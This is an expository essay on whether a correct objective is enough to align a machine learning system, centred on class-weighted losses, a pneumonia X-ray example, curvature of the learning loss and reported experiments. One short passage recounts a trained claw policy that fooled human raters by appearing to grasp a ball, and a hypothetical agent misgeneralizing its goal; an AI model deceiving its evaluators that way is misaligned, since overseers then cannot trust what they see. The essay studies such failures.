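# Is a correctly specified human objective enough to align a machine?

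## What would it mean for a correct objective to be enough?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the central problem of AI alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, rather than goals nobody intended. Engineers build a modern AI system by choosing a number that measures how badly it is doing, then training it, which means changing it bit by bit so that the number falls. A good deal of alignment research therefore concerns how to make this number reflect what people want. If someone managed that, would training on the number produce a system that pursues what people want?

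The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised the worry about badly stated purposes in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Checkers programs could by then beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he expected learning machines to take on more serious work. He warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points but sacrifice the nation if the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. When a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, Wiener wrote, they must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

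Many researchers since have treated alignment as mainly the problem of stating the purpose correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, begin with King Midas, whose wish left out most of what he cared about. In their model, a robot in a world of limited resources optimizes a measure that covers only some of the things a person values. Under conditions they specify, optimizing any fixed measure of this kind eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. If the stated objective were complete, they say, the usual assumption that better optimization brings more value would be "surely justified". They think a complete statement is impractical, if not impossible, so their theorems are about incomplete ones and do not depend on that remark.

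In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), the economists Autor, Caplin and two colleagues quote Wiener's warning and ask a question it leaves open, whether a correct objective, which is almost certainly necessary for alignment, is also sufficient. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) had already said in half a sentence that even the best objectives alone cannot ensure safety, but Autor and colleagues offer a case small enough to check.

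### An X-ray, a probability and a loss

A hospital wants a program that looks at chest X-rays and advises whether to treat for pneumonia. The program can err by raising a false alarm, which inconveniences a healthy patient, or by missing a case, which may cost a life. Autor and colleagues suppose that medical ethics makes a missed case 99 times as costly as a false alarm. That is the whole of the human objective here. It fits in a table with four entries, one for each combination of decision and true state: zero for either correct decision, 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss. (One can state the same objective as a utility to maximize or a cost to minimize, and nothing turns on which.)

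The figure of 99 is illustrative. Real radiologists seem to treat the two errors as less unequal. *Roy Models*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), gives an estimate by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that 3,199 radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration acted, on average, as if a missed pneumonia were about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

The program has two parts. A neural network takes the X-ray's pixels and outputs a probability of pneumonia. A separate rule then turns that probability into advice, a step machine-learning engineers call post-processing.

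Training sets the values of the network's very many parameters. Engineers run X-rays with known diagnoses through the network and score each output with a loss function, a number that is larger the worse the output. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss is 0.11 when the network gave pneumonia a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gave 10%. The computer then calculates how steeply the average loss would rise or fall if each parameter were slightly increased, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This process, called gradient descent, repeats over many passes through the data. The steps depend only on the slope of the loss, so a faint shadow in the images will come to affect the network's output if, and to the extent that, responding to it lowers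 the loss.

An X-ray seldom shows for certain whether a patient has pneumonia. Among X-rays that the network cannot distinguish, some come from sick patients and some from healthy ones. The share of sick patients in that group is the posterior, the probability of pneumonia given the information the network has extracted about the case. It depends on the network as well as the patient, because a network that made finer distinctions would split the same group into patients at high risk and patients at low risk.

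Whether the network's output equals the posterior is a separate question. If it does, the network is calibrated, meaning, for example, that a fifth of the X-rays it marks 20% show pneumonia. But a network can be calibrated without learning anything from the images. In a hospital where 2% of patients have pneumonia, a network that outputs 2% for every X-ray is perfectly calibrated.

Training pushes outputs towards the posterior only if the loss has the right shape. Write *q* for the posterior and *p* for the output. The average logarithmic loss is

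−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

and setting its slope to zero gives *p* = *q*. With a posterior of 20%, for instance, an output of 20% incurs an average loss of 0.50, an output of 10% incurs 0.54, and an output of 50% incurs 0.69. A loss that is lowest, on average, only at the true posterior is strictly proper. Some perfectly reasonable-looking losses fail this test. Suppose engineers scored the network by the plain distance between its output and the truth, counting pneumonia as 1 and health as 0. The average is then *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, and with a posterior of 20% the lowest value comes at an output of zero. Training on that loss would turn a one-in-five risk of pneumonia into no risk at all.

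### Where the 1% threshold comes from

Given a calibrated probability *p*, the hospital's costs dictate what to do with it. Treating the patient costs 1 if the patient is healthy, so (1 − *p*) on average. Not treating costs 99 if the patient is sick, so 99*p* on average. Treatment is the better choice when

99*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + 99) = 1%.

Medical statisticians have long used the general version. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold as *L*/(*L* + *P*), where *L* is the loss from treating a healthy patient and *P* is the profit from treating a sick one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the rule for any number of possible diagnoses as choosing the one with the lowest expected cost. One can also use the rule in reverse to infer costs from behaviour. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who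 would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but refuse it at any lower risk, must regard a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The radiologists' ratio of 6.7 corresponds to a threshold of about 13%.

The ratio of 99 to 1 describes patients exactly at the threshold, so treating a hundred of them means treating 99 needlessly to catch one. Autor and colleagues write at one point that the loss should lead the machine to produce false positives 99 times as often as false negatives, but the rule does not require that. The total number of each kind of error depends on how well the network separates the sick from the healthy, and a network that separated them perfectly would make neither.

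The hospital can account for its costs either after training or during it. In ex post weighting, it trains with an ordinary strictly proper loss and then applies the 1% cut-off. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn supports this, and its documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* cautions that the default 50% cut-off is most likely not the best one for a task with its own table of costs. In weighted training, the hospital instead multiplies the loss on every pneumonia case by 99. The multiplied loss is no longer strictly proper. When the posterior probability of pneumonia is 1%, the network now gets the lowest loss by outputting 50%, so the default 50% cut-off is equivalent to the 1% cut-off under the ordinary loss.

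So for any given posterior, the two methods lead to the same advice. If they serve patients differently, they must have led the network to learn different posteriors from the same X-rays.

### The aligned learning premise

For this hospital, a correct objective would be enough if training the network with the 99-to-1 ratio gave advice at least as good, by the hospital's own costs, as training it any other way. The assumption behind this practice is that training on the human's objective gives better performance by that objective, because the objective then informs what the machine learns. Autor and colleagues call this the aligned learning premise.

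The premise looks hard to dispute. No network learns everything there is to learn from an X-ray. If one did, the choice of loss would hardly matter, because the hospital could apply its cut-off after training. A real network will blur some distinctions between patients, and it seems sensible that how harmful each kind of mistake is should affect which ones. A trainee radiologist who knows that missed pneumonias kill people will presumably spend longer on the faint shadows.

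A more technical argument concerns rare diseases. An online textbook chapter, *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, grants that moving the threshold is provably optimal when the posteriors are correct. But it warns that a network trained mostly on healthy patients may devote almost none of its capacity to the sick ones, leaving its probabilities too coarse for even a perfectly placed threshold to be useful. On that view, the costs have to enter training. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that precedent supports this, since weighted losses have brought gains on benchmark datasets and engineers use them routinely. But their own experiments, on chest X-rays and everyday images, went against the premise.

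### How a system can fail its designer

The most familiar way for a machine to end up misaligned is for the designer to write down the wrong objective. Wiener's bottle factory is an example, and Ngo and colleagues recount one from actual research. Engineers wanted a claw to pick up a ball, and trained its policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the approval of people who watched through a camera. The trained policy merely held the claw in the camera's line of sight to the ball, which those people mistook for a grasp. Asking whether a correct objective is enough means assuming the designer has avoided this mistake, so wrong objectives are not discussed further here.

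Training on the right objective may still teach the system too little. In the hospital example, weighting the loss 99 to 1 might leave the network worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones than the same network trained without the weights. The network would have learned its task less well rather than learned a different goal, and its errors can show up on patients much like those in the training data.

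Even if the objective is right, the system may acquire a different goal that happens to fit it during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, in a training set where all the doors are red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward, though correct at every step, cannot favour one goal over the other. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may then navigate skilfully to the red objects, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

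### Incentives for a machine that wants nothing

Autor and colleagues write that a correctly specified objective may carry "possibly pathological" implicit incentives into machine learning. That language sounds odd applied to an image classifier. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does not aim at anything. Its human designer did whatever optimizing took place. Image classifiers are generally similar, since training optimizes them for low error but they don't optimize anything themselves.

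For a trained network, an incentive is the slope of the loss. The more that distinguishing two groups of patients would lower the loss, the stronger the incentive to distinguish them. An incentive is pathological if following the slope leads to a worse result on the same objective that defines the loss. When Autor and colleagues remark that even the machine would prefer a different loss, they mean that training on the different loss and then adjusting the outputs yields a lower value of the original loss. They model the network as if it first forms a posterior and then chooses an output, but stress that it need not go through these steps. Only experiments can show whether this model is a good guide to what training does.

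The two papers use the terms inner and outer alignment differently. For Hubinger and colleagues, outer alignment is the match between the loss and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the match between the loss and the trained network's internal objective. It applies only when the network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. If the maze agent plans its route towards red things, outer alignment holds and inner alignment fails.

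Autor and colleagues borrow the terms "inner" and "outer" by analogy but give them different meanings. Their inner problem is turning a posterior into an output that reflects how bad each error is, and their outer problem is learning the posteriors from the X-rays. They also speak of external alignment, when the finished system maximizes the human's expected utility, and internal alignment, when training produces the model that does best on its own loss. Readers who apply the 2019 meanings to the 2025 paper will misunderstand it. The hospital's possible failure has no obvious name in the 2019 vocabulary. Outer alignment holds because the loss reflects how bad the hospital considers each error, and a classifier that optimizes nothing has no internal objective that could be misaligned.

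## How can a correct objective weaken what a machine learns?

Autor and colleagues explain the hospital's possible failure by dividing the network's work into two tasks. The network learns by extracting information from the X-ray, then chooses what to output for the patient given that information. The same loss shapes both tasks, so engineers who change the loss to get better choices also change what the network learns. According to the paper, weighting the loss 99 to 1 sets the choice incentive correctly but weakens the learning incentive. The weaker incentive matters because, as Autor notes in his lecture slides, frictions keep the machine from learning everything.

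Economists had already encountered a version of this problem when paying human forecasters. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, point out that a proper scoring rule (a proper loss turned into a payment) gets people to report honestly the forecasts they have already formed. But it may pay so little extra for an informed forecast that gathering the information isn't worth the effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of an expert who must forecast tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can practise flipping it today, at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule makes her report her belief truthfully, but some rules lead her to practise more than others, which reduces her error.

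Autor and colleagues use the forecaster only as a model of a network, because a network pays no fee to process an X-ray. They published the theory as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates such papers without peer review. But the paper's main results are short enough to check by hand.

### The right incentive for choosing

The first step is to write the hospital's objective into a loss. Expressed as a table of utilities, the objective assigns 99 to treating a sick patient, 1 to leaving a healthy patient alone and 0 to either mistake. This table implies the same decisions as the earlier table of costs, because the right decision is still better than the wrong one by 99 for a sick patient and by 1 for a healthy one.

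Write *ℓ*(*p*, *y*) for the ordinary loss when the network outputs *p* and the truth is *y*, and *u*(*y*′, *y*) for the utility of deciding *y*′ when the truth is *y*. Autor and colleagues define the utility-weighted loss as

*ℓᵘ*(*p*, *y*) = Σ *u*(*y*′, *y*) *ℓ*(*p*, *y*′), summing over every decision *y*′.

For each decision, the formula takes the loss the network would incur if that decision were correct and multiplies it by how much good the decision would do this patient. In the hospital's table, only the correct decision does any good, so only that decision's term is nonzero. The loss is 99 times −ln *p* for a sick patient and −ln(1 − *p*) for a healthy one, which is ordinary weighted training.

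Unlike a single weight per disease, the general formula also covers mistakes that are only partly bad. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and a diagnosis of bronchitis would still get him treatment 40% as valuable as the right treatment. The loss on his X-ray is −ln(output for pneumonia) − 0.4 ln(output for bronchitis).

Given a posterior *q*, which output makes the average utility-weighted loss as low as possible? Let *ū*(*y*, *q*) be the expected utility of decision *y* under that posterior. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the best output for each class is

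*pᵘ*(*y*) = *ū*(*y*, *q*) / Σ *ū*(*y*′, *q*),

the expected utility of deciding *y* as a share of the total over all decisions. The theorem requires a strictly proper ordinary loss, utilities that are never negative, and at least one useful decision for every possible truth.

The proof mostly consists of changing the order of a sum. Averaging *ℓᵘ*(*p*, *y*) over the possible truths and collecting the terms that share a decision gives

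Σ *ū*(*y*′, *q*) *ℓ*(*p*, *y*′).

This has the same form as the average of the ordinary loss, with expected utilities in place of probabilities. The expected utilities may not add up to one, but dividing each by their total fixes that, and it doesn't move the loss's lowest point because it only divides the loss by a positive number. A strictly proper loss is lowest when the output equals the distribution used for the averaging, so this loss is lowest when the output equals the expected utilities divided by their total.

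If a patient has a 20% risk of pneumonia, treatment has an expected utility of 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 and no treatment has 0.8, so the best output is 19.8/20.6, or about 96%. The class with the largest output is always the decision with the highest expected utility, so the default 50% cut-off suits a network trained with the weights.

So the weighted loss affects choices the way its users hope. But the theorem holds for any posterior, including that of a network that has learned almost nothing, so it can't be used to predict which posterior the network will learn.

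### What the network has learned, apart from what it outputs

To study learning separately, Autor and colleagues need a measure of it that does not depend on how the network reports. They get one by grouping patients according to the network's output, *P*. Everyone in a group has the same output, so the group's average loss depends only on that output and on the shares of sick and healthy patients in the group. Call those shares *Q*. Averaging over all the groups gives what the paper calls the learning identity:

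E[*ℓ*(*P*, *Y*)] = E[*ℓ̄*(*P*, *Q*)], where *Q* is the probability of each truth given the output *P*.

Here *Y* is the truth and *ℓ̄*(*p*, *q*) is the average loss from output *p* when the truth has distribution *q*.

The identity only regroups an average, but it lets an engineer use outputs and diagnoses alone to calculate what the machine has learned. It also works when the outputs are badly calibrated, as they are by design after weighted training. Suppose a network trained with the 99-to-1 weights outputs 50% for 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia. Then *P* is 50% and *Q* is 1%. An unweighted network that output 1% for the same 10,000 X-rays would have learned exactly as much about them.

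The average loss is the lowest loss attainable with the information in *Q* plus the extra loss from outputting something other than the best report. In the earlier example of a 20% posterior and a 50% output, the average loss is 0.69, of which 0.19 comes from the bad report and the rest is unavoidable. Autor and colleagues call the unavoidable part, *H*(*q*), the residual learning loss, and much of the machine-learning literature calls it the Bayes risk. For a given loss function, the average of *H*(*q*) depends only on what the network has learned.

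This definition counts only information that reaches the output. If a network distinguishes two kinds of patient internally but gives both the same output, *Q* treats them as one kind. Autor and colleagues mention extending the framework to a network's internal representations but leave this for later work. They also assume an infinitely large dataset. In a small dataset, each X-ray might have its own output, so every *Q* would be 0 or 1, as if the network had learned everything.

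### The marginal value of learning

Proposition 2 of the paper describes how the residual learning loss changes with the posterior. It states that *H* is a concave, smooth function, and that its slope in the direction of each class is the utility-weighted loss the network would incur, at its best output, if that class were the truth:

∂*H*/∂*q*(*y*) = *ℓᵘ*(*pᵘ*(*q*), *y*).

For a fixed output, the average loss is a straight line in *q*, because changing *q* only changes the mix of sick and healthy patients. Each possible output has its own line. At each posterior, *H* is the height of the lowest line, so *H* follows the lower edge of all the lines, which can only bend downwards. At any posterior, *H* touches the line for the best output there and has the same slope. By Theorem 1 there is only one best output, so *H* has no corners.

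Most engineers use the special case of class-weighted cross-entropy, meaning the logarithmic loss with a single weight *w*(*y*) for each class. The best output becomes

*p*(*y*) = *w*(*y*) *q*(*y*) / Σ *w*(*k*) *q*(*k*), summing over the classes *k*,

and the slope in the direction of class *y* becomes −*w*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*). Autor and colleagues see two opposing effects in this slope. A larger weight on pneumonia multiplies the slope directly. It also pushes the output for pneumonia towards 100%, where the logarithm is close to zero. If the output is near 100% for almost any X-ray, a closer look at the X-ray will hardly change it, and the loss hardly improves.

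With only two classes, let *q* be the probability of pneumonia, *p* the output for pneumonia, *w*₁ the weight on pneumonia and *w*₀ the weight on health. The slope of *H* is then

−*w*₁ ln *p* + *w*₀ ln(1 − *p*).

Autor and colleagues plot this for weights in a ratio of 99 to 1 and for equal weights, but do not list the values. The figures in the rest of this example are calculated here from the formulas, using weights of 0.99 and 0.01, then 0.5 and 0.5, so that each pair adds up to one.

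At a posterior of 30%, the best output is 30% for the network with equal weights and 0.297/(0.297 + 0.007), or 97.7%, for the network with 99-to-1 weights. The slope of the learning loss is 0.42 with equal weights and −0.015 with the 99-to-1 weights, almost 30 times smaller in size. According to the paper, a correct objective can weaken learning in this way.

### Why curvature is the better measure

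However, the slope cannot fully measure the value of learning. With equal weights, it is zero at a posterior of 50%, which would mean that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to learn more about the patients whose diagnosis is most uncertain. Weighted training, with a slope of −0.036 at that point, would give it a stronger incentive. The comparison at 30% also depends partly on the choice of 30%, because the weighted learning loss peaks at a posterior of about 22% and is nearly flat around there.

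The slope is misleading because learning never moves posteriors in only one direction. Suppose a network starts to respond to a faint shadow and can now split a group of patients with a 30% risk into two. If one new group has a higher risk, the other must have a lower one, because the average across all the patients is still 30%. Posteriors always average to the prior, the share of sick patients in the whole population. To a first approximation, the slope's contributions from the higher and lower posteriors therefore cancel.

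We can also put this algebraically. Adding a straight line *a* + *bq* to *H* changes its slope by *b* everywhere. But with a prior of *μ*, it adds *a* + *bμ* to every network's average loss, however much the network has learned. The slope can therefore take almost any value without changing how much learning reduces the average loss.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, measures the value of what a network has learned as *H*(*μ*) − E[*H*(*Q*)], the drop in the best attainable loss compared with knowing only the prior. For a small piece of learning, take a group with posterior *q* and split it into two equal halves at *q* + *ε* and *q* − *ε*. The loss falls by

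*H*(*q*) − ½*H*(*q* + *ε*) − ½*H*(*q* − *ε*) ≈ −½*ε*² *H*″(*q*).

The slope has dropped out, leaving only the curvature, *H*″. Chen and Yu reach the same conclusion for human forecasters, whose gain from information depends on the curvature of a function associated with the scoring rule. Autor and colleagues say that weighting flattens the learning loss as a whole, but their explanation relies mostly on the size of the derivative.

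The curvature follows from the slope. Let *D* = *w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*), so that the best output is *p* = *w*₁*q*/*D*. As *q* rises, this output rises at the rate *w*₀*w*₁/*D*². As the output rises, the slope of *H* changes at the rate

−*w*₁/*p* − *w*₀/(1 − *p*) = −*D*/*q* − *D*/(1 − *q*) = −*D*/(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Multiplying the two rates gives the formula in Gans's Proposition 1:

*H*″(*q*) = −*w*₀*w*₁ / (*q*(1 − *q*)*D*).

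With equal weights of 0.5, *D* is always 0.5 and the curvature is −1/(2*q*(1 − *q*)). With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, *D* is 0.01 + 0.98*q*. Dividing the weighted curvature by the unweighted one gives

0.0198 / (0.01 + 0.98*q*).

Calculated from these formulas, the two measures compare as follows.

| Posterior | Best output, 99-to-1 weights | Slope, equal weights | Slope, 99-to-1 weights | Curvature with 99-to-1 weights, as a multiple of the curvature with equal weights |
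|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 3.45 | 2.38 | 1.80 |
| 1% | 50.0% | 2.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 91.7% | 1.10 | 0.061 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 97.7% | 0.42 | −0.015 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 99.0% | 0 | −0.036 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 99.9% | −1.10 | −0.067 | 0.022 |

So weighting strengthens the learning incentive by up to a factor of about 2 for patients whose risk is below 1%, and removes most of it for patients whose risk is above 10%. The weighted and unweighted incentives are equal exactly at the hospital's cut-off for treatment, as they would be for any pair of weights that add up to one. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal learning loss is higher under weighting at extreme probabilities, and infer that weighted training might give the best learning incentives where early learning is very easy. Near zero, weighting has this advantage only below a posterior of about 1 in 10,000 by their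 measure, but below 1 in 100 by curvature.

The curvature formula is exact only for tiny improvements, but larger ones behave similarly. If a network learns to split a group with a 50% risk into equal halves at 40% and 60%, its average loss on that group falls by 0.0101 with equal weights and by 0.0004 with the 99-to-1 weights. If it splits a group with a 1% risk into equal halves at 0.5% and 1.5%, the loss falls by 0.00066 with equal weights and by 0.00068 with the 99-to-1 weights.

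The total incentive to learn is how much the average loss would fall if a model went from knowing only how common the disease is to knowing every diagnosis for certain. In a hospital where 2% of patients have pneumonia, that total is 0.049 with equal weights and 0.019 with the 99-to-1 weights. The 99-to-1 weights would raise the total only for a disease that fewer than about 1 in 4,000 patients have.

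Curvature also directly affects gradient descent. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) sets out a standard result about proper losses. If a network estimates the risk as *q̂* and the true posterior is *q*, the slope of the average loss with respect to the estimate is the error, *q̂* − *q*, times the size of the curvature at *q̂*. To apply this to the weighted network, one first translates its inflated output back into the risk it implies. If both networks overestimate a risk of 40% as 50%, the slope that corrects the error is about 25 times smaller in the weighted one.

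### Does the hospital need the learning it loses?

None of this yet shows that the hospital is worse off, and there is an argument that it should be better off. Reid and Williamson also describe how any ordinary proper loss can be built from simple yes-or-no decisions, each with its own cut-off. The loss's weight on each cut-off is the size of the curvature at that point. The ordinary logarithmic loss puts weight on every cut-off, as if it were meant for clinics that treat at a 1% risk as well as clinics that treat at 50% or 90%.

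The hospital has only one cut-off, at 1%. It gains nothing directly from discovering that a group with a 50% risk is two groups with risks of 40% and 60%, because it treats all of these patients either way. A loss designed only for this hospital would have all its curvature at 1%. Weighted training comes closer to this than unweighted training does. The curvature of its loss is about 640 times as high at 1% as at 50%, compared with about 25 times for the unweighted loss. Weighting reduces the incentive to learn distinctions the hospital would not use and concentrates the remaining incentive on low-risk patients, where the hospital's decisions are made. This looks like an example of the aligned learning premise.

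Economic theory does not treat concentrated curvature as a defect either. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies a forecaster who either makes an effort or does not, under a limit on the payments. The best rule is V-shaped, with all of its curvature at a single point. The paper credits Zermeño with showing in 2011 that a V-shaped rule also induces a given level of effort at the lowest expected payment. Chen and Yu find that the best rule depends on what information the forecaster can obtain. When the designer knows exactly what that information is, the best rule has a similar shape. When the forecaster can go on refining a prediction indefinitely, the best rule is quadratic or logarithmic, depending on the kind of information.

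Weighted training can hurt the hospital, then, only if learning about high-risk patients helps with patients near 1%. That is plausible for a neural network, because the same parameters process every X-ray. A network might learn the signs of pneumonia from obvious cases and then respond to the same signs where they are faint. If weighting removes most of the obvious cases' influence on training, the network could get worse at the faint ones too. But this is an assumption about how networks learn, and Autor and colleagues' theorems do not contain it. Theorem 1 and Proposition 2 hold for any learner, including one for which weighted training would work perfectly well, so whether weighting does harm has to be tested by experiment.

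### Why larger weights do not help

Where weighting dampens the incentive to learn, making all the weights larger would strengthen it, but could not match the unweighted incentive at every posterior. Matching the unweighted curvature at a posterior of 50% would take weights about 25 times as large, and the curvature close to zero would then be 50 times the unweighted curvature. Scaling the weights multiplies the curvature by the same factor everywhere, so the multiple in the table's last column would still fall by a factor of 99, the ratio of the weights, as the posterior goes from near zero to near one.

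Autor and colleagues also argue that the scale of the loss makes no practical difference to training. Engineers who multiplied the loss by 25 would have to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to keep the calculation stable, and the two changes would cancel out.

Adam, the widely used training method that Autor and colleagues applied to the chest X-rays, does this cancelling automatically. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying every gradient by *c* multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by *c*, so the step stays the same (*Adam*, 2014). *CreditFilter* (2026), a paper on weighting the training signal in reinforcement learning, gives conditions for this to hold exactly: the factor must apply from the start of training, no cap on gradient size may be active,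 and the small constant that Adam adds to the bottom of the fraction must be negligible. A change in the ratio between class weights may not cancel, because it can change the direction of the gradient.

*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows the difference in forecasting models trained simultaneously on three data sources whose gradients differed greatly in size. Switching to Adam removed the overall inflation of the gradients, but the same source still dominated training. Pneumonia should likewise keep its weight relative to the other class under Adam.

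Gans disagrees in part. In his model, training minimizes the loss plus a separate cost of learning, so multiplying the weights makes more learning worthwhile. Some real training works this way. Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, and if they multiply the loss on the data by 25 but leave the penalty alone, the penalty restrains the network less. So when a fixed penalty limits learning, larger weights may increase learning of every kind, but they still would not correct the tilt towards very low probabilities.

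Autor and colleagues also consider what happens as the ratio of the weights grows without limit. With a ratio of 999 to 1, the curvature at a posterior of 10% falls to 2% of its unweighted value. If all the weight falls on pneumonia, the best output is 100% for every X-ray. *H* is then zero everywhere, so the machine gains nothing by learning. In this extreme case, though, the loss still matches the hospital's objective. All the weight falls on pneumonia only if false alarms don't matter, and a hospital in that position should treat everybody without looking at the X-rays, so it has no use for learning either.

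### One objective, many losses

More than one set of utilities can represent the correct objective, because adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change the preferences they express. Autor and colleagues therefore remark that Theorem 1's requirement that utilities are never negative and not all zero is innocuous. That is right for decisions, but adding a constant makes a large difference to learning.

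Suppose the hospital adds 99 to every entry in its table. Treating a sick patient now has a utility of 198 and not treating one has 99, while treating a healthy patient has 99 and not treating one has 100. The hospital's preferences and its 1% cut-off stay the same. Theorem 1 still applies, so the utility-weighted loss built from the new table still gives a perfect choice incentive. But at a posterior of 30%, the best output is now 56% instead of 98%. The curvature at 1% is now only 1.8 times the curvature at 50%. It was about 640 times with the old table, and 25 times even with the unweighted loss.

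Both losses express the hospital's objective correctly but reward very different learning, so a correct objective alone does not determine what a network has an incentive to learn. The dampening that Autor and colleagues describe comes from combining the objective with a loss that gives every mistake a utility of zero. Engineers almost always write the loss this way, since it amounts to putting a weight on each class.

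## What happened when the premise was tested?

Autor and colleagues tested the aligned learning premise by training the same kind of network with and without class weights, then scoring both on the weighted objective. If the premise is right, the networks trained with weights should score better, because they were trained on that objective. Instead, they had a worse weighted loss on average in all seven versions of the experiment. Their final decisions were also no better on average in any version, though the differences in decisions were mostly small, and two versions showed no difference to three decimal places.

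### Fifteen labels for an X-ray

The X-rays come from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest images with computer-generated labels for fourteen diseases. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with exactly one label, counting "No Finding" as a label. They trained on 70% of the images, tested on 20%, and used the remaining 10% only to decide when to lower the learning rate.

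Each X-ray therefore belongs to one of 15 classes, and the network has to name the right one. This task differs slightly from the hospital's choice of whether to treat. Before any rescaling, the objective gives 99 points for correctly naming the emphasised disease, 1 point for correctly naming any other class, and 0 for any wrong answer.

The network was a DenseNet, an image classifier with 121 layers, which had already learned to recognise everyday objects in the ImageNet photo collection. Autor and colleagues adapted the public code of an earlier X-ray classifier, CheXNeXt, and kept most of its settings. They reduced the image size from CheXNeXt's 512 by 512 pixels to 224 by 224 so that the computer could process 16 images at a time instead of 8. Each network trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and was tested after each one. They repeated the training five times in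 each condition because the same procedure produces a slightly different network each time.

They emphasised four diseases in turn: pneumonia, which made up 0.3% of the training images; cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 1.2%; pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), 2.4%; and infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung), 10.5%. The same ratio of 99 to 1 gives the pneumonia images 23% of the total weight in the loss, but the infiltration images 92%.

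A fifth version weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, so that all 15 classes counted equally in total. Engineers often do this to keep common classes from outweighing rare ones, so this version tests a widespread practice more than a statement about how bad different errors are.

### Cats and maple trees

The other experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs divided evenly into 10 and 100 classes, respectively. The network was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. It cuts each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them with the type of architecture used in large language models. It too had already been trained on a large photo collection. Autor and colleagues fine-tuned it on the CIFAR pictures and tested it every 100 steps.

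They put the 99-to-1 weight on the class the network classified least accurately, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. This made the test fair to the premise, because the network was already nearly perfect on the other classes and weighting one of those could hardly have improved anything.

A weight of 99 would also make the loss larger overall, and a difference in results might then reflect nothing more than larger training steps. To prevent this, Autor and colleagues rescaled the weights so that a network knowing only the class frequencies, *μ*, and outputting exactly those would have the same loss in both conditions:

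*ℓ̄ʷ*(*μ*, *μ*) = *ℓ̄*(*μ*, *μ*),

where *ℓ̄ʷ* is the average weighted loss and *ℓ̄* the average unweighted loss. For CIFAR-10 this works out at a weight of 9.17 for cats and 0.093 for everything else.

### The results

In the ex post condition, Autor and colleagues trained the network without weights, then multiplied its outputs by the class weights and rescaled them to add up to one. In both conditions, they took the class with the largest output as the decision. They scored the outputs by weighted loss, where lower is better, and the decisions by classification utility, the average number of rescaled points earned per image. The table gives averages over five runs, each measured at its best point on the test data.

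| Emphasis | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Inverse probability | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
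| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Losses and utilities in different rows are not comparable, because each row has its own weights.

Luck in training is unlikely to explain the result for loss. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five ex post runs had a lower weighted loss than the best of the five weighted runs. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen in any given row about once in 252 tries. The rows are not seven independent confirmations, though, because the five X-ray versions share their images. They could also share their unweighted networks, since the emphasis is applied only after training.

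### The same network without the adjustment

Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted network on pneumonia without adjusting its outputs. On both weighted loss and utility, these raw predictions did worse than those from weighted training.

This is expected. Without adjustment, a network that gives a patient a 20% chance of pneumonia and a 60% chance of being healthy will answer "No Finding", even though the 99-to-1 objective strongly favours "pneumonia". The raw and adjusted versions have learned the same things because they are the same network.

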